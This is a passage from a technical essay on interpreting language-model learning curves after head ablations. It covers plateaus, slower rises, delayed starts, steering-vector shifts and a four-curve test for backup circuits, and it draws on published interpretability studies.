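A plateau can be an improvement when the examples in the prompt have wrong labels. A model that learns from such examples gets worse as the prompt grows, so a flat curve means that it has stopped following them. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) swapped the labels consistently, so that, for example, every business story might be labelled "Sports". They compared these prompts with correctly labelled ones, using zero to 40 examples. In the intact GPT-J, the accuracy gap between the two tended to grow with the number of examples, averaging 28 percentage points at 40.

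On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the specific wrong label that the examples taught, so it was not simply becoming confused. Relative to guessing, it chose that label twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues then zeroed five heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question. This reduced the accuracy gap between correctly and wrongly labelled prompts by 38.9% on average across 14 datasets. Zeroing five random heads barely improved accuracy on the wrongly labelled prompts.

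A smaller difference does not by itself show that the heads copied wrong labels, because a damaged model that guesses will also beat one that reliably gives wrong answers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* reports that ablating task-learning heads raised accuracy when the labels were reversed, which guessing could also explain. Guessing is a less likely explanation for Halawi and colleagues' results, because accuracy on correctly labelled prompts fell by only about 1 percentage point, and guessing would have lowered it much further.

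A larger ablation supported the same conclusion. Zeroing every attention head after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Zeroing the perceptrons in the same layers left accuracy with wrong labels almost unchanged, at 38.0%.

More than half of the difference remained after the five-head ablation. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the components responsible, or that zeroing the heads may itself have done harm. They measured how the difference grows with more examples in the intact model, but not in the ablated one. If it stopped growing in the ablated model, the remaining components would no longer be learning from additional wrong examples, but if it kept growing at a lower level, another route would still be copying them.

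## Reading a slower rise

If an ablated model's log-odds keep rising but gain less from each example, something in the model is still learning. The simplest explanation is that several heads each supply part of the evidence, and the ablation removed only some of them. But an ablation can also produce this slope in other ways, such as by making the model misread some examples. The slope alone therefore doesn't show that the remaining heads do the same job as the ablated ones.

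### Adding up evidence from several heads

Suppose that each head $h$ in a group extracts some evidence from every example, and that these contributions add up in log-odds. The rate in the curve equation is then a sum, $k = \sum_h k_h$. Ablating heads that supply a share $s$ of this sum leaves a rate of $(1-s)k$. If the offset and ceiling stay the same, the half-rise point becomes

$$N'_{1/2} = \left(-\frac{b}{(1-s)k}\right)^{1/(1-a)} = (1-s)^{-1/(1-a)}\,N_{1/2} .$$

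If an ablation removes half of the rate, then $s = 0.5$. When all examples are equally informative ($a = 0$), the multiplier is $0.5^{-1} = 2$, so the ablated model needs twice as many examples. When returns diminish with $a = 0.5$, the multiplier is $0.5^{-2} = 4$. The multiplier is larger in the second case because each additional example adds less evidence than the one before.

| Share of the rate removed | Examples needed, $a = 0$ | Examples needed, $a = 0.5$ |
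|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Severe damage of this kind can look like a plateau. If an intact model reaches its half-rise point at 16 shots, removing 90% of the rate at $a = 0.5$ would move that point to 1,600 shots. A curve measured up to 144 shots would barely rise.

The share $s$ is a share of the evidence, not of the number of heads. A few strong heads might supply half of the rate, while dozens of weak ones supply very little.

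The additive account makes a prediction that researchers can check at every shot count. The log-odds deficit should be a fixed share of what the intact model has gained since zero shots:

$$\frac{z_{\text{intact}}(N) - z_{\text{ablated}}(N)}{z_{\text{intact}}(N) - z_{\text{intact}}(0)} = s .$$

This assumes that the ablation leaves the zero-shot score unchanged. If the ratio falls from 50% at four shots to 20% at 64, the remaining heads do relatively better with more examples, and a single reduced rate doesn't describe the damage. If the account is right, ablating two separate groups of heads together should also remove the sum of their shares. A larger joint loss would suggest that one group backs up the other.

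### Other causes of the same slope

An ablation may leave the amount of evidence intact but make the model read it less reliably. Suppose each example adds 1 to the log-odds when the model reads its label correctly and subtracts 1 when it mistakes the label for the other one. A model that reads 75% of the labels correctly gains 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per example on average, which is half the normal rate.

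Misreading should also make results vary more between prompts. After 16 of these examples, the average gain would be 8, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Removing half of the evidence from every example would give the same average gain but halve whatever variation the intact model showed. Testing many sets of examples at each shot count would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

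In reward tasks, the ablation may weaken an error signal. A learner of this kind compares each outcome with what it expected and corrects its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference. If the same reward $R$ keeps coming and the estimate starts at zero, then after $n$ outcomes the estimate is

$$V_n = R\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right] .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is halfway to $R$ after about 7 outcomes. Halving the error signal has the same effect as lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05, which moves the halfway point to about 14 outcomes.

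Reversing the rewards partway through could distinguish a weak error signal from missing evidence. Once both models have learned the original rewards, the model with the weak error signal should take about twice as long as the intact model to change its preference. If the ablation instead removed a fixed share of the evidence from each outcome, it would shrink the old and new evidence equally, so an ablated model with no initial preference would switch after about as many reversed outcomes as the intact model.

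Finally, the slower rise may not occur on any single prompt. Suppose that the ablated model learns nothing on a share $m$ of prompts and performs normally on the rest. Its mean log-odds are

$$m\,b + (1-m)\left(b + kN^{1-a}\right) = b + (1-m)\,kN^{1-a} ,$$

which is exactly the curve for a rate reduced by the share $m$. The mean probability of the right answer is different, as the following figures show for $b = -4$, $k = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and a floor and ceiling of 0 and 1:

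| Shots | Mean log-odds in both cases | Mean probability, half the rate on every prompt | Mean probability, no learning on half of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 144 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

A plot of mean log-odds alone would show a slower rise in both cases. On a plot of mean probability, the mixture plateaus at about one half. The log-odds of individual prompts would distinguish the two cases, since in a mixture they form two groups that move further apart with each example.

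### Induction heads that share a task

Some of the clearest evidence that heads can share a task comes from a very small model. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads in each layer. Every prompt showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one, and the model had to give the repeated character's label. The trained model scored 99.99%, compared with the 50% expected from picking one of the two labels at random.

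All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads. Accuracy was still about 98% when the researchers turned off the strongest one, and it was about the same when they turned off the other seven instead. Turning off any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, although some of them could do much of the task alone. With one of them as the only second-layer head left on, the model reached 75% accuracy.

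With accuracy this close to its ceiling, an ablation can remove much of the model's margin before many answers change. The small effects of removing heads one at a time are therefore weak evidence that none of them matters much.

A small drop in accuracy might conceal a much larger drop in the margin between the right label and the other label in the prompt. For a rough calculation, suppose this margin is normally distributed across prompts. An accuracy of 99.99% then puts the average margin 3.7 standard deviations above zero, and 98% puts it 2.1 above. If the spread stayed the same, the ablation removed about 45% of the average margin. Removing the strongest head would leave about 55% of the margin, and so would keeping only that head. Those shares add up to 110%, fairly close to the 100% that the additive account predicts, though the spread probably changed too.

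Loss is more sensitive here. Singh and colleagues turned the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the loss fell at each step. It also fell at each step when they left the strongest head off throughout. They therefore describe the heads as additive. The falling loss shows that every extra head helped, but not that the heads' contributions to the log-odds sum exactly.

Imperfect attention also contributed. With only the strongest second-layer head turned on, the model got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. When the researchers forced that head to attend only to the correct label, errors fell to 58, so most of its mistakes came from imperfect attention. Some other heads still made many errors with perfect attention, so they also copied labels unreliably. Extra heads may help partly by correcting one another's mistakes.

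The evidence for a mixture is weaker. If each head handled its own set of prompts, the other heads should do unusually well on prompts where the strongest head fails. Singh and colleagues found that the other heads mostly did worse on those prompts. One head scored 56.4% on them, compared with 64.7% overall, which suggests the prompts were simply hard. But the heads did specialize somewhat by label. With perfect attention, the strongest head made a larger share of its mistakes on two labels, and two other heads copied those labels almost perfectly.

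Every prompt in this study had two labelled characters, so the study has no learning curve over context. Its plotted curves show performance over training. The shared work makes it reasonable to predict a slower rise after ablation, but testing this would require training the model on prompts with different numbers of examples.

### Deficits along 4,096 tokens

Kapl and colleagues measured the damage at every position in a long text, which gives a curve. Their three models each apply 36 layers in sequence but reach that depth in different ways. The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model grew from four layers by repeated duplication of four-layer blocks, and the copies then trained independently. The looped model runs one block of eight layers twice, so it has 28 distinct layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

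In all three models, ablating 9% of the heads caused a deficit that largely levelled off when those were function vector heads but grew with position when they were induction heads. The researchers measured the deficit on 10,000 documents, using mean ablation with the same exclusions as Yin and Steinhardt.

The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the dense model did. Ablating function vector heads caused smaller deficits in them than in the dense model at most positions, and ablating induction heads caused larger deficits at later positions. Late in the text, ablating induction heads did more harm to both models than ablating function vector heads, whereas in the dense model function vector heads remained more important throughout.

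The grown model's history may explain this. Its twelve strongest induction heads all descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of the twelve came from just two of those four, both of which already had strong induction behaviour before the first duplication. Copies of the same head may well supply similar evidence, as the additive account assumes, although they could have diverged during later training.

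When an ablated model's deficit grows, the model may still be improving or may have stopped. Comparing the growth of the deficit with the fall in the intact model's loss shows which. If the intact loss falls by 0.2 nats between two positions and the deficit grows by 0.05, the ablated model has improved by 0.15. If the deficit also grows by 0.2, the ablated model has stopped improving. Kapl and colleagues report this only from about token 50 to token 500, where each ablated model's in-context learning score measures its remaining improvement. They report no such score for later text, so the growing deficit there could mean either a slower rise or a plateau.

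The size of the intact improvement also matters when comparing models, because a model that improves more over the context has more improvement to lose. When intact, the grown and looped models predicted early tokens worse than the dense model and then improved more. The grown model overtook the dense model at around token 1,000, while the looped model's loss remained higher to the end. Suppose an ablation removes 0.1 nats of one model's 0.4-nat improvement and 0.15 nats of another's 0.6-nat improvement. The second deficit is larger, but both models have lost a quarter of their improvement. Dividing the growth in each model's deficit by its intact improvement would show whether the grown and looped models lost a larger share than the dense model.

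A change in the mix of tokens could also explain the growing deficit. Later in a document, more words and phrases have appeared before, so the model has more opportunities to copy. Suppose that ablating induction heads raises the loss by 1 nat on tokens the model could have copied and has no effect on the others. If the share of copyable tokens rises from 10% early in the text to 30% later, the average deficit grows from 0.1 to 0.3 nats, even though the effect on each copyable token stays the same. Measuring the deficit separately for tokens with and without an earlier match would test this.

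The measurement scale is a less likely explanation, because a constant deficit in log-odds produces a shrinking deficit in loss as the model becomes more confident. For the same reason, the constant deficit in loss from ablating function vector heads could correspond to a growing deficit in log-odds.

Ablating function vector heads could produce a level deficit even if those heads contribute to in-context learning. They might identify the kind of text within the first few dozen tokens and supply that information at every later position. General damage to the model could also produce a level deficit. Kapl and colleagues ablated random heads when measuring few-shot performance and the in-context learning score, but their position-by-position plots compare only the two chosen kinds of head.

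On ten-shot prompts, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even in the grown and looped models. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the differences between the dense, grown and looped models could be due to chance in training.

### Switching off a reward-error feature

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) tested whether a language model uses an error signal by having Llama 3 70B play a simple game. In each episode, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose left or right again to earn points. The rewards were fixed, and the prompt listed the results of all earlier episodes. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes.

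A standard algorithm called Q-learning solves such games by estimating the value $Q(x,u)$ of each action $u$ in each state $x$. After an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $x'$, the algorithm computes a temporal difference error and uses it to correct the estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') - Q(x,u), \qquad Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\,\delta .$$

The discount $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. This lets the first choice gain value from the points the second choice earns.

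Demircan and colleagues looked for this signal with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. In layer 34 of 80, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) later identified individual neurons that encode such errors.) Before each choice, Demircan's team set this feature to zero and replaced the layer's output with the autoencoder's resulting reconstruction.

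The model then earned significantly fewer points, and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer did not worsen the fit. This control was needed because the reconstruction alone could have disrupted the model.

Demircan and colleagues plotted the points earned in each episode, with and without the feature. They report worse overall performance without it, but don't estimate how quickly each curve rose or what level it reached. Their result shows that the feature matters for learning in this game, but not whether removing it slowed the rise or lowered the level reached.

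The design makes that hard to determine even from complete curves. The first seven episodes used random choices, so the model controlled only the remaining 23. The game has four possible paths. If the random choices were evenly split between left and right, the best path had appeared in about 87% of the runs before the model made its first choice. A deficit at that point could mean that the model had learned less from the random episodes or was worse at using what it had learned.

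Thirty episodes may also be too few to see a slow learner catch up. An estimate that closes 10% of the remaining gap in each episode has closed 96% of the initial gap after 30 episodes, while one that closes 5% has closed 79%. The slower learner would still be improving, but on a noisy plot its curve could look as if it had settled at a lower level.

The model's own choices could also have given it a less informative history, which would exaggerate the damage. Another experiment avoided this problem by giving every version of Llama the same record of moves and rewards from Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid, and having it predict the agents' moves. Switching off four features that closely tracked the error significantly reduced the probability Llama gave to the agents' moves, while switching off four control features hardly changed it. This is better evidence that the features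 help the model use its context, but the researchers again report no separate estimate of the rate or the final level.

A third task had no rewards. The model read a sequence of 401 words that followed a path through a network of 15 connected words, and had to predict the next word at each step. Each word had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Switching off one error-tracking feature lowered average accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. If those averages cover the whole sequence, the lower figure would fit either a constant accuracy of 18.9% or an accuracy that rose steadily from chance (1 in 15) to 25% over about 267 steps and then stayed there.

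After the researchers switched off the feature in layer 64 that best matched the error, later layers in this task again contained features that correlated strongly with the error. Other components may therefore carry or recompute the signal. If so, the intervention weakened the signal without removing it, which would naturally produce a slower rise. Showing this in the reward game would require running it for many more episodes and giving the intact and altered models the same recorded history before each choice.

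## Reading a delayed start

An ablated model with a delayed start stays at a low score for longer than the intact model, then improves about as fast. It is tempting to conclude that another part of the model took over once it had enough examples. That is one possible cause, but two others involve no backup circuit:

- The ablation lowered the model's starting belief in the task, so the model needs more evidence to accept it.
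- The ablation strengthened a competing habit, such as giving each label its usual meaning, and the examples have more to overcome.
- The ablation removed the main route to the answer, and a backup route works only once the prompt contains enough examples.

### What to measure

| Cause | Log-odds at zero shots | Slope | Components that become active late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower starting belief | Lower against every wrong answer | Normal from the first example | None |
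| Stronger habit | Lower against the habitual answer only | Normal from the first example | None |
| Late backup route | Unchanged | Nearly flat, then about normal | Heads that matter only in the ablated model, and only at higher shot counts |

If a task has only two answers, a lower starting belief and a stronger habit look the same, because both lower the log-odds of one answer against the other. A third answer can distinguish them. Suppose the examples rotate three sentiment labels, so that each sentence has a label the examples teach, its usual label and a remaining one. A stronger habit lowers the log-odds of the taught label against the usual label, but not against the remaining one.

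A lower start and a late backup can produce identical curves after the first few examples. Take the intact model from the earlier examples, whose log-odds after $N$ shots are $-4 + \sqrt{N}$. One ablation lowers its start by 2. Another leaves the start alone but stops all learning until a backup route begins to work at four shots:

| Shots | Log-odds, intact | Log-odds, lower start | Log-odds, late backup | Probability, lower start | Probability, late backup |
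|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | −4 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −3 | −5 | −4 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

At zero shots, the two ablated models differ by 2 in log-odds but by less than 2 percentage points in probability. An experiment that starts at five shots, or records only accuracy, would not show the difference.

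Accuracy can also make a parallel shift look like a threshold. If all the prompts are about equally hard, a mechanism seems to switch on at 36 shots in the model that starts lower, even though the model's log-odds have been rising at the normal rate since the first example.

### When a habit competes with the examples

Swapping familiar labels measures a model's habit of relying on their usual meanings. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B twelve labelled sentences, using either natural labels such as "animal" and "food" or the same words swapped. The log-odds of the label that the examples taught averaged 5.40 with natural labels and 0.35 with swapped ones. Half the sum of these figures, about 2.87, is the part due to the examples, and half the difference, about 2.52, is the part due to what the words usually mean.

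Gao and Gao also found 54 heads that suppress the meaning part. Removing them one at a time raised it by amounts that add up to 3.6 nats. If an ablation raised the meaning part by 1 nat and left the other part unchanged, the log-odds on swapped labels would fall from 0.35 to −0.65. The model would need more examples to prefer the taught label, even though no backup was involved. Gao and Gao took these measurements only with twelve examples. Measuring both parts at every shot count would show whether an ablation had strengthened the meaning part or weakened the other one.

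A strong enough habit can make a delay look like a plateau. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that large models followed flipped labels, while small models mostly kept to the usual meanings even when every example was flipped. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which smaller models struggled to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. If a small model's log-odds for the flipped labels are still rising, it may follow the examples once it has seen more of them.

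### Sharp rises without new components

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examined whether new components become active as examples accumulate. Each example was a pattern of three arbitrary tokens whose last token repeated either the first or the second, and the model had to complete a new pattern. When the last token repeated the first, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 93% with four.

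Despite this jump, the circuit used largely the same heads throughout. Wessel scored each head by patching it at every shot count from one to ten. In two of the circuit's three stages, at least four of the top five heads stayed the same from one shot count to the next. The effects of individual heads grew up to eightfold, but no stage switched on suddenly.

Patching in these heads' activations from ten-shot prompts raised one-shot accuracy from 17% to 88%, so the circuit could already do most of the task with one example if it received a strong enough signal. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* also found that the heads for each task stayed consistent from four examples to ten. Both studies used intact models, so they don't show whether an ablated model would recruit other heads.

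Even a bend in the log-odds can have a cause other than a backup. Gao and Gao found a gating signal in Qwen3-4B that lets later heads read the labels in the prompt once a label has repeated. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. It could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels repeated, so a lack of evidence about each label doesn't explain the low rate with one example per class.

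An ablation that weakened this gate could delay learning without involving a backup. Ablating 16 heads that detect repeated labels lowered the log-odds by 0.28 on prompts with four examples, and adding the gate signal back returned the log-odds to within 0.04 of normal. We would expect such a recovery if the ablation had weakened a signal but left the route intact. The same ablation had no consistent effect on the log-odds in two other models.

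With a late backup, removing the backup heads should instead hurt the ablated model at, say, 40 shots but not at four, and should have little effect on the intact model at either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that researchers can measure backup activity directly, since known backup heads became steadily more active as the main heads were turned down. However, the paper varied only the strength of the ablation, not the number of examples.

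### Moving the curve with steering

The best evidence that a change in starting belief can shift a whole learning curve comes from Bigelow and colleagues. They chose five personas that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was unlikely to adopt without examples: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they used 1,000 questions, each asking whether a particular statement was something the model would say.

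To make a steering vector, they averaged the model's activations for answers that matched the persona and subtracted the average for answers that did not. They then added $m$ times this vector at layer 12, where steering worked best. They tested 33 values of $m$ from −10 to 10 at 25 shot counts from zero to 128, with 100 random sets of examples for each combination.

If steering changes only the starting belief, the log-odds should be

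$$z(N,m) = b + \lambda m + kN^{1-a} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the effect of one unit of steering and the other symbols are those of the curve equation. The half-rise point follows from the earlier formula, with $b + \lambda m$ in place of $b$.

For the intact model in the table, steering that lowers the log-odds by 2 moves the half-rise point from 16 shots to 36, and steering that raises them by 2 moves it to 4. The shift is therefore larger when steering lowers the log-odds (20 shots) than when it raises them by the same amount (12 shots).

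The measured curves followed this pattern. They were S-shaped when plotted against $N^{1-a}$, and steering towards the persona moved them left and steering away moved them right. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to 29 of the steering strengths, repeatedly leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicting their results. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour across the five personas.

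This is good support for a parallel shift, though the test was fairly easy because most of the omitted steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit. The equation also kept the rate $k$ the same at every strength, and the researchers did not report whether letting $k$ vary with strength would have improved the predictions.

They also tested a task where the model had to override familiar meanings. They gave Llama sentences of financial news whose positive, neutral and negative labels had been rotated. The steering vector was the difference between activations for the rotated and standard labels. Examples and steering again combined as the equation predicts, with a correlation of 0.96. The model learned the new labels, but needed many more examples than for the personas. This fits a strong initial tendency to use the standard labels, although the rotated labels may also have supplied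 less evidence per example.

### Where the steering account is weaker

Bigelow and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and traits. For some, they also compared predicted and measured half-rise points:

| Model and task | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for half-rise points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rotated sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |
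| Llama-3.1-8B, traits it already favours | 0.87 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The fit was weakest for traits the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science. Some of the curves for these traits rose more sharply or levelled off earlier. The curves also started higher, so less of the rise was visible, and a narrow range of probabilities tends to lower a correlation. For Qwen, the correlation was lower for half-rise points, so an equation can predict probabilities well overall and still misplace the rise. Steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

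Steering shifts the curve only up to a certain strength. Beyond that threshold, which differed between personas, the probability of a matching answer moved towards 0.5, even with very long prompts. The same intervention can therefore delay a curve at low strength and flatten it at high strength. Ablation might also delay the curve when it removes a few heads and flatten it when it removes many, which is another reason to measure the curve at several ablation sizes.

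The equation also depends on steady evidence. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model read a story and rated after each sentence how happy or sad it was. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and steering shifted their path. When each new sentence can be evidence for or against the same answer, a late rise may only mean that the relevant part of the story came late.

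### How ablation differs from steering

Steering leaves the model's components in place, whereas an ablation may take away some of the starting belief and some of the evidence from the examples together. If it removes an amount $d$ of the starting log-odds and a share $s$ of the accumulated evidence, the log-odds deficit is

$$D(N) = d + s\,kN^{1-a} .$$

Steering away from the task gives a constant deficit, but the deficit from ablation grows with the number of examples unless $s$ is zero. The two effects can be hard to tell apart on a plot of probability. With $d = 1$ and $s = 0.25$, the ablated model in the running example has log-odds of −2 at 16 shots, the same as the model with the lower start. It reaches its half-rise point at about 44 shots, compared with 36 for the model with the lower start. By 144 shots its log-odds are 4, compared with 6 for the other model, so its curve has a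 lower slope as well as a later rise.

Function vector heads carry information from the examples, so ablating them could easily remove evidence. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the last token of a prompt read only one example at a time, which gave them a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector for the whole prompt, whether the prompt had three, five or ten examples. When they added this sum to prompts without examples, it also recovered most of the function vector's effect.

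This does not establish that the function vector carries more evidence with each added example. Attention weights sum to one, so a head may average the examples instead of adding them up. In the heads that Gao and Gao studied, total attention to matching labels stayed nearly constant as the number of labels grew. In one head it was 0.18 with six matching labels and 0.19 with nine. If function vector heads behave similarly, ablating them might cause a fairly constant deficit even though they carry evidence. A parallel shift after ablation is therefore weaker evidence about the starting belief than a parallel shift after steering.

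Ablation can also disable heads that a steering vector relies on. Wessel added a function vector to prompts with no examples, which raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86% on patterns that repeat the first token. When the heads that retrieve the answer were ablated, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. Changing the starting belief would probably not help much in that case, because the model could no longer act on it.

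An ablation can accidentally steer the model. If the replacement value interferes with the task, the curve may move right even when the head contributed nothing to learning.

### Ablation studies with a measured delay

Very few ablation studies trace a few-shot learning curve one example at a time, and none of the main ablation studies reports a clear delayed start. Yin and Steinhardt and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* each tested only one number of examples. Saanum and colleagues plotted accuracy along a sequence and reported lower performance, but not a later rise.

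Crosbie and Shutova tested only three example counts (zero, five and ten), which is too few to locate a delay. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, ablating a random 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points with no examples, 1.7 with five and 2.5 with ten. General damage may matter less to accuracy once examples have shown the format, so this partial recovery is not enough to infer a backup circuit.

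Kapl and colleagues found the closest match to a parallel shift when they ablated function vector heads, which raised the loss by a roughly constant amount. A model with a constant extra loss needs more text to reach any given loss, so its curve looks delayed. But a constant increase in loss is not necessarily a constant change in log-odds, and they did not vary the number of examples in their few-shot ablations.

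### Late in the prompt and late in training

Studies often describe in-context learning as emerging late in training, which is different from a delayed start in the prompt. Kapl and colleagues trained small models to label a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled ones. Models that reused layers learned to do this in fewer training steps than an ordinary 12-layer model, and all of them eventually reached almost 100% accuracy. Every prompt had eight examples, so the 12-layer model's later rise in accuracy doesn't show how many examples it needed once trained.

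*Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) likewise used two labelled examples in each prompt while different circuits emerged in successive phases of training. A circuit that forms late in training may work from the first example in a prompt, even if an earlier circuit needs many. To find out how many examples a circuit needs, a researcher has to hold the trained model fixed and vary the number in the prompt.

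## Testing for backup circuits

A backup circuit can hide the effect of an ablation, so testing for one requires disabling the suspected backup as well. This takes four learning curves from the same prompts: with the model intact, with heads A ablated, with the suspected backup heads B ablated, and with both ablated.

### The four-curve test

Let $z_0(N)$ be the intact model's log-odds after $N$ examples, and let $z_A(N)$, $z_B(N)$ and $z_{AB}(N)$ be the log-odds without A, without B and without both. The deficits are

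$$d_A = z_0 - z_A, \qquad d_B = z_0 - z_B, \qquad d_{AB} = z_0 - z_{AB} ,$$

and the test compares the joint deficit with the sum of the separate ones:

$$R(N) = d_{AB}(N) - d_A(N) - d_B(N) .$$

The sign of $R$ depends on how A and B work together. Suppose that between them they supply an amount $E$ of the log-odds:

| Arrangement | $d_A$ | $d_B$ | $d_{AB}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable: either can supply all of $E$ | 0 | 0 | $E$ | $E$ |
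| Additive: A supplies $e$ and B supplies $E - e$ | $e$ | $E - e$ | $E$ | 0 |
| In series: B needs A's output to supply $E$ | $E$ | $E$ | $E$ | $-E$ |

A previous-token head and the induction head that reads its output work in series. Once either is removed, removing the other does not reduce performance further. The eight heads that Singh and colleagues described as additive should give an $R$ near zero.

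Suppose the log-odds are 4.0 in the intact model, 3.6 without A, 3.5 without B and 0.5 without both. The deficits are 0.4, 0.5 and 3.5, so $R = 3.5 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 2.6$. Removing A lowers the log-odds by 0.4 when B is present and by 3.0 when B is absent, and the difference is again 2.6. Testing A and B only one at a time would therefore make both seem to matter little. In this case A and B can mostly substitute for each other, but each makes a small contribution that the other can't replace.

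The test needs log-odds because $R$ calculated from accuracy can be nonzero even when the effects of A and B are additive. Suppose that removing either one subtracts 2 from the log-odds and removing both subtracts 4. If the intact model is at 4, the probability of the right answer is 0.98 before any removal, 0.88 with either group removed and 0.50 with both removed, and $R$ calculated from these probabilities is +0.28. If the intact model is at 0, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02, and $R$ is −0.28. On a plot of accuracy, the same two groups would look like steps in series after a few examples and like backups after many.

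Groups A and B must not share any heads. A shared head's contribution counts in both single deficits but only once in the joint deficit, which pushes $R$ below zero. This can happen with induction heads and function vector heads, because some heads score highly as both.

General damage can shift $R$ in the opposite direction if losing A makes the model fragile, so that any further ablation does more damage. Ablating a random group of the same size from the same layers, instead of B, shows how much of $R$ comes from this fragility.

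$R$ is also noisier than any single curve because it combines four measurements. If each has an independent standard error of 0.1, $R$ has a standard error of 0.2. Calculating $R$ separately for each prompt and then averaging usually reduces the noise, since a hard prompt lowers all four log-odds.

### How R changes with the number of examples

A positive $R$ at zero shots means A and B back each other up in something other than learning from examples, such as keeping to the answer format. The change in $R$ from this value as examples are added is the evidence about in-context learning.

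Suppose that A's route has gathered evidence $e_A(N)$, B's has gathered $e_B(N)$, and the model follows whichever is stronger. Working through the four curves gives

$$R(N) = \min\left[e_A(N),\, e_B(N)\right] ,$$

so $R$ is the evidence that the weaker route could supply on its own. It grows with $N$ if both routes learn, even when the backup is no better at fifty shots than at five relative to the main route. Dividing $R$ by the joint deficit allows for this. A constant ratio means that the backup covers the same share of the work throughout. If the ratio rises, the backup is becoming more capable as examples accumulate, and if it falls, the backup reaches its own ceiling while the main route keeps learning.

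This can settle the question that a delayed start leaves open. In the earlier example of a late backup, the intact log-odds were $-4 + \sqrt{N}$ and the backup began to work at four shots. The four curves would be:

| Shots | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | $R$ | $R / d_{AB}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | – |
| 4 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 50% |
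| 36 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 67% |
| 64 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 6 | 75% |

Removing B alone has no effect at any shot count, so an ordinary search for important heads would miss it. If removing A had only lowered the starting belief, removing B as well would make no further difference, and $R$ would stay at zero.

$R$ can also change sign as the shot count rises. It would go from negative to positive if B needed A's output at low shot counts but could read the examples directly at high ones.

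The test requires a candidate for B. Researchers can find candidates by removing A and looking for components whose removal now does more harm than it did before. If they chose the components with the largest increases and calculated $R$ on the same prompts, they would overestimate $R$, because some of the increases are due to chance. The four curves should therefore come from fresh prompts.

### Backup name movers and the Hydra effect

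Researchers first saw this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, among the heads that supply "Mary" in the sentence about the bottle of milk. Wang and colleagues (2022) called these heads "name movers" and used "backup name movers" for the later heads that replace them after an ablation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, a later paper by Rushing and Nanda, reports that on a wider range of text the backup heads, despite their label, sometimes copy names in the intact model too. They also start copying if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Backup heads and name movers therefore seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers may cancel once they have acted.

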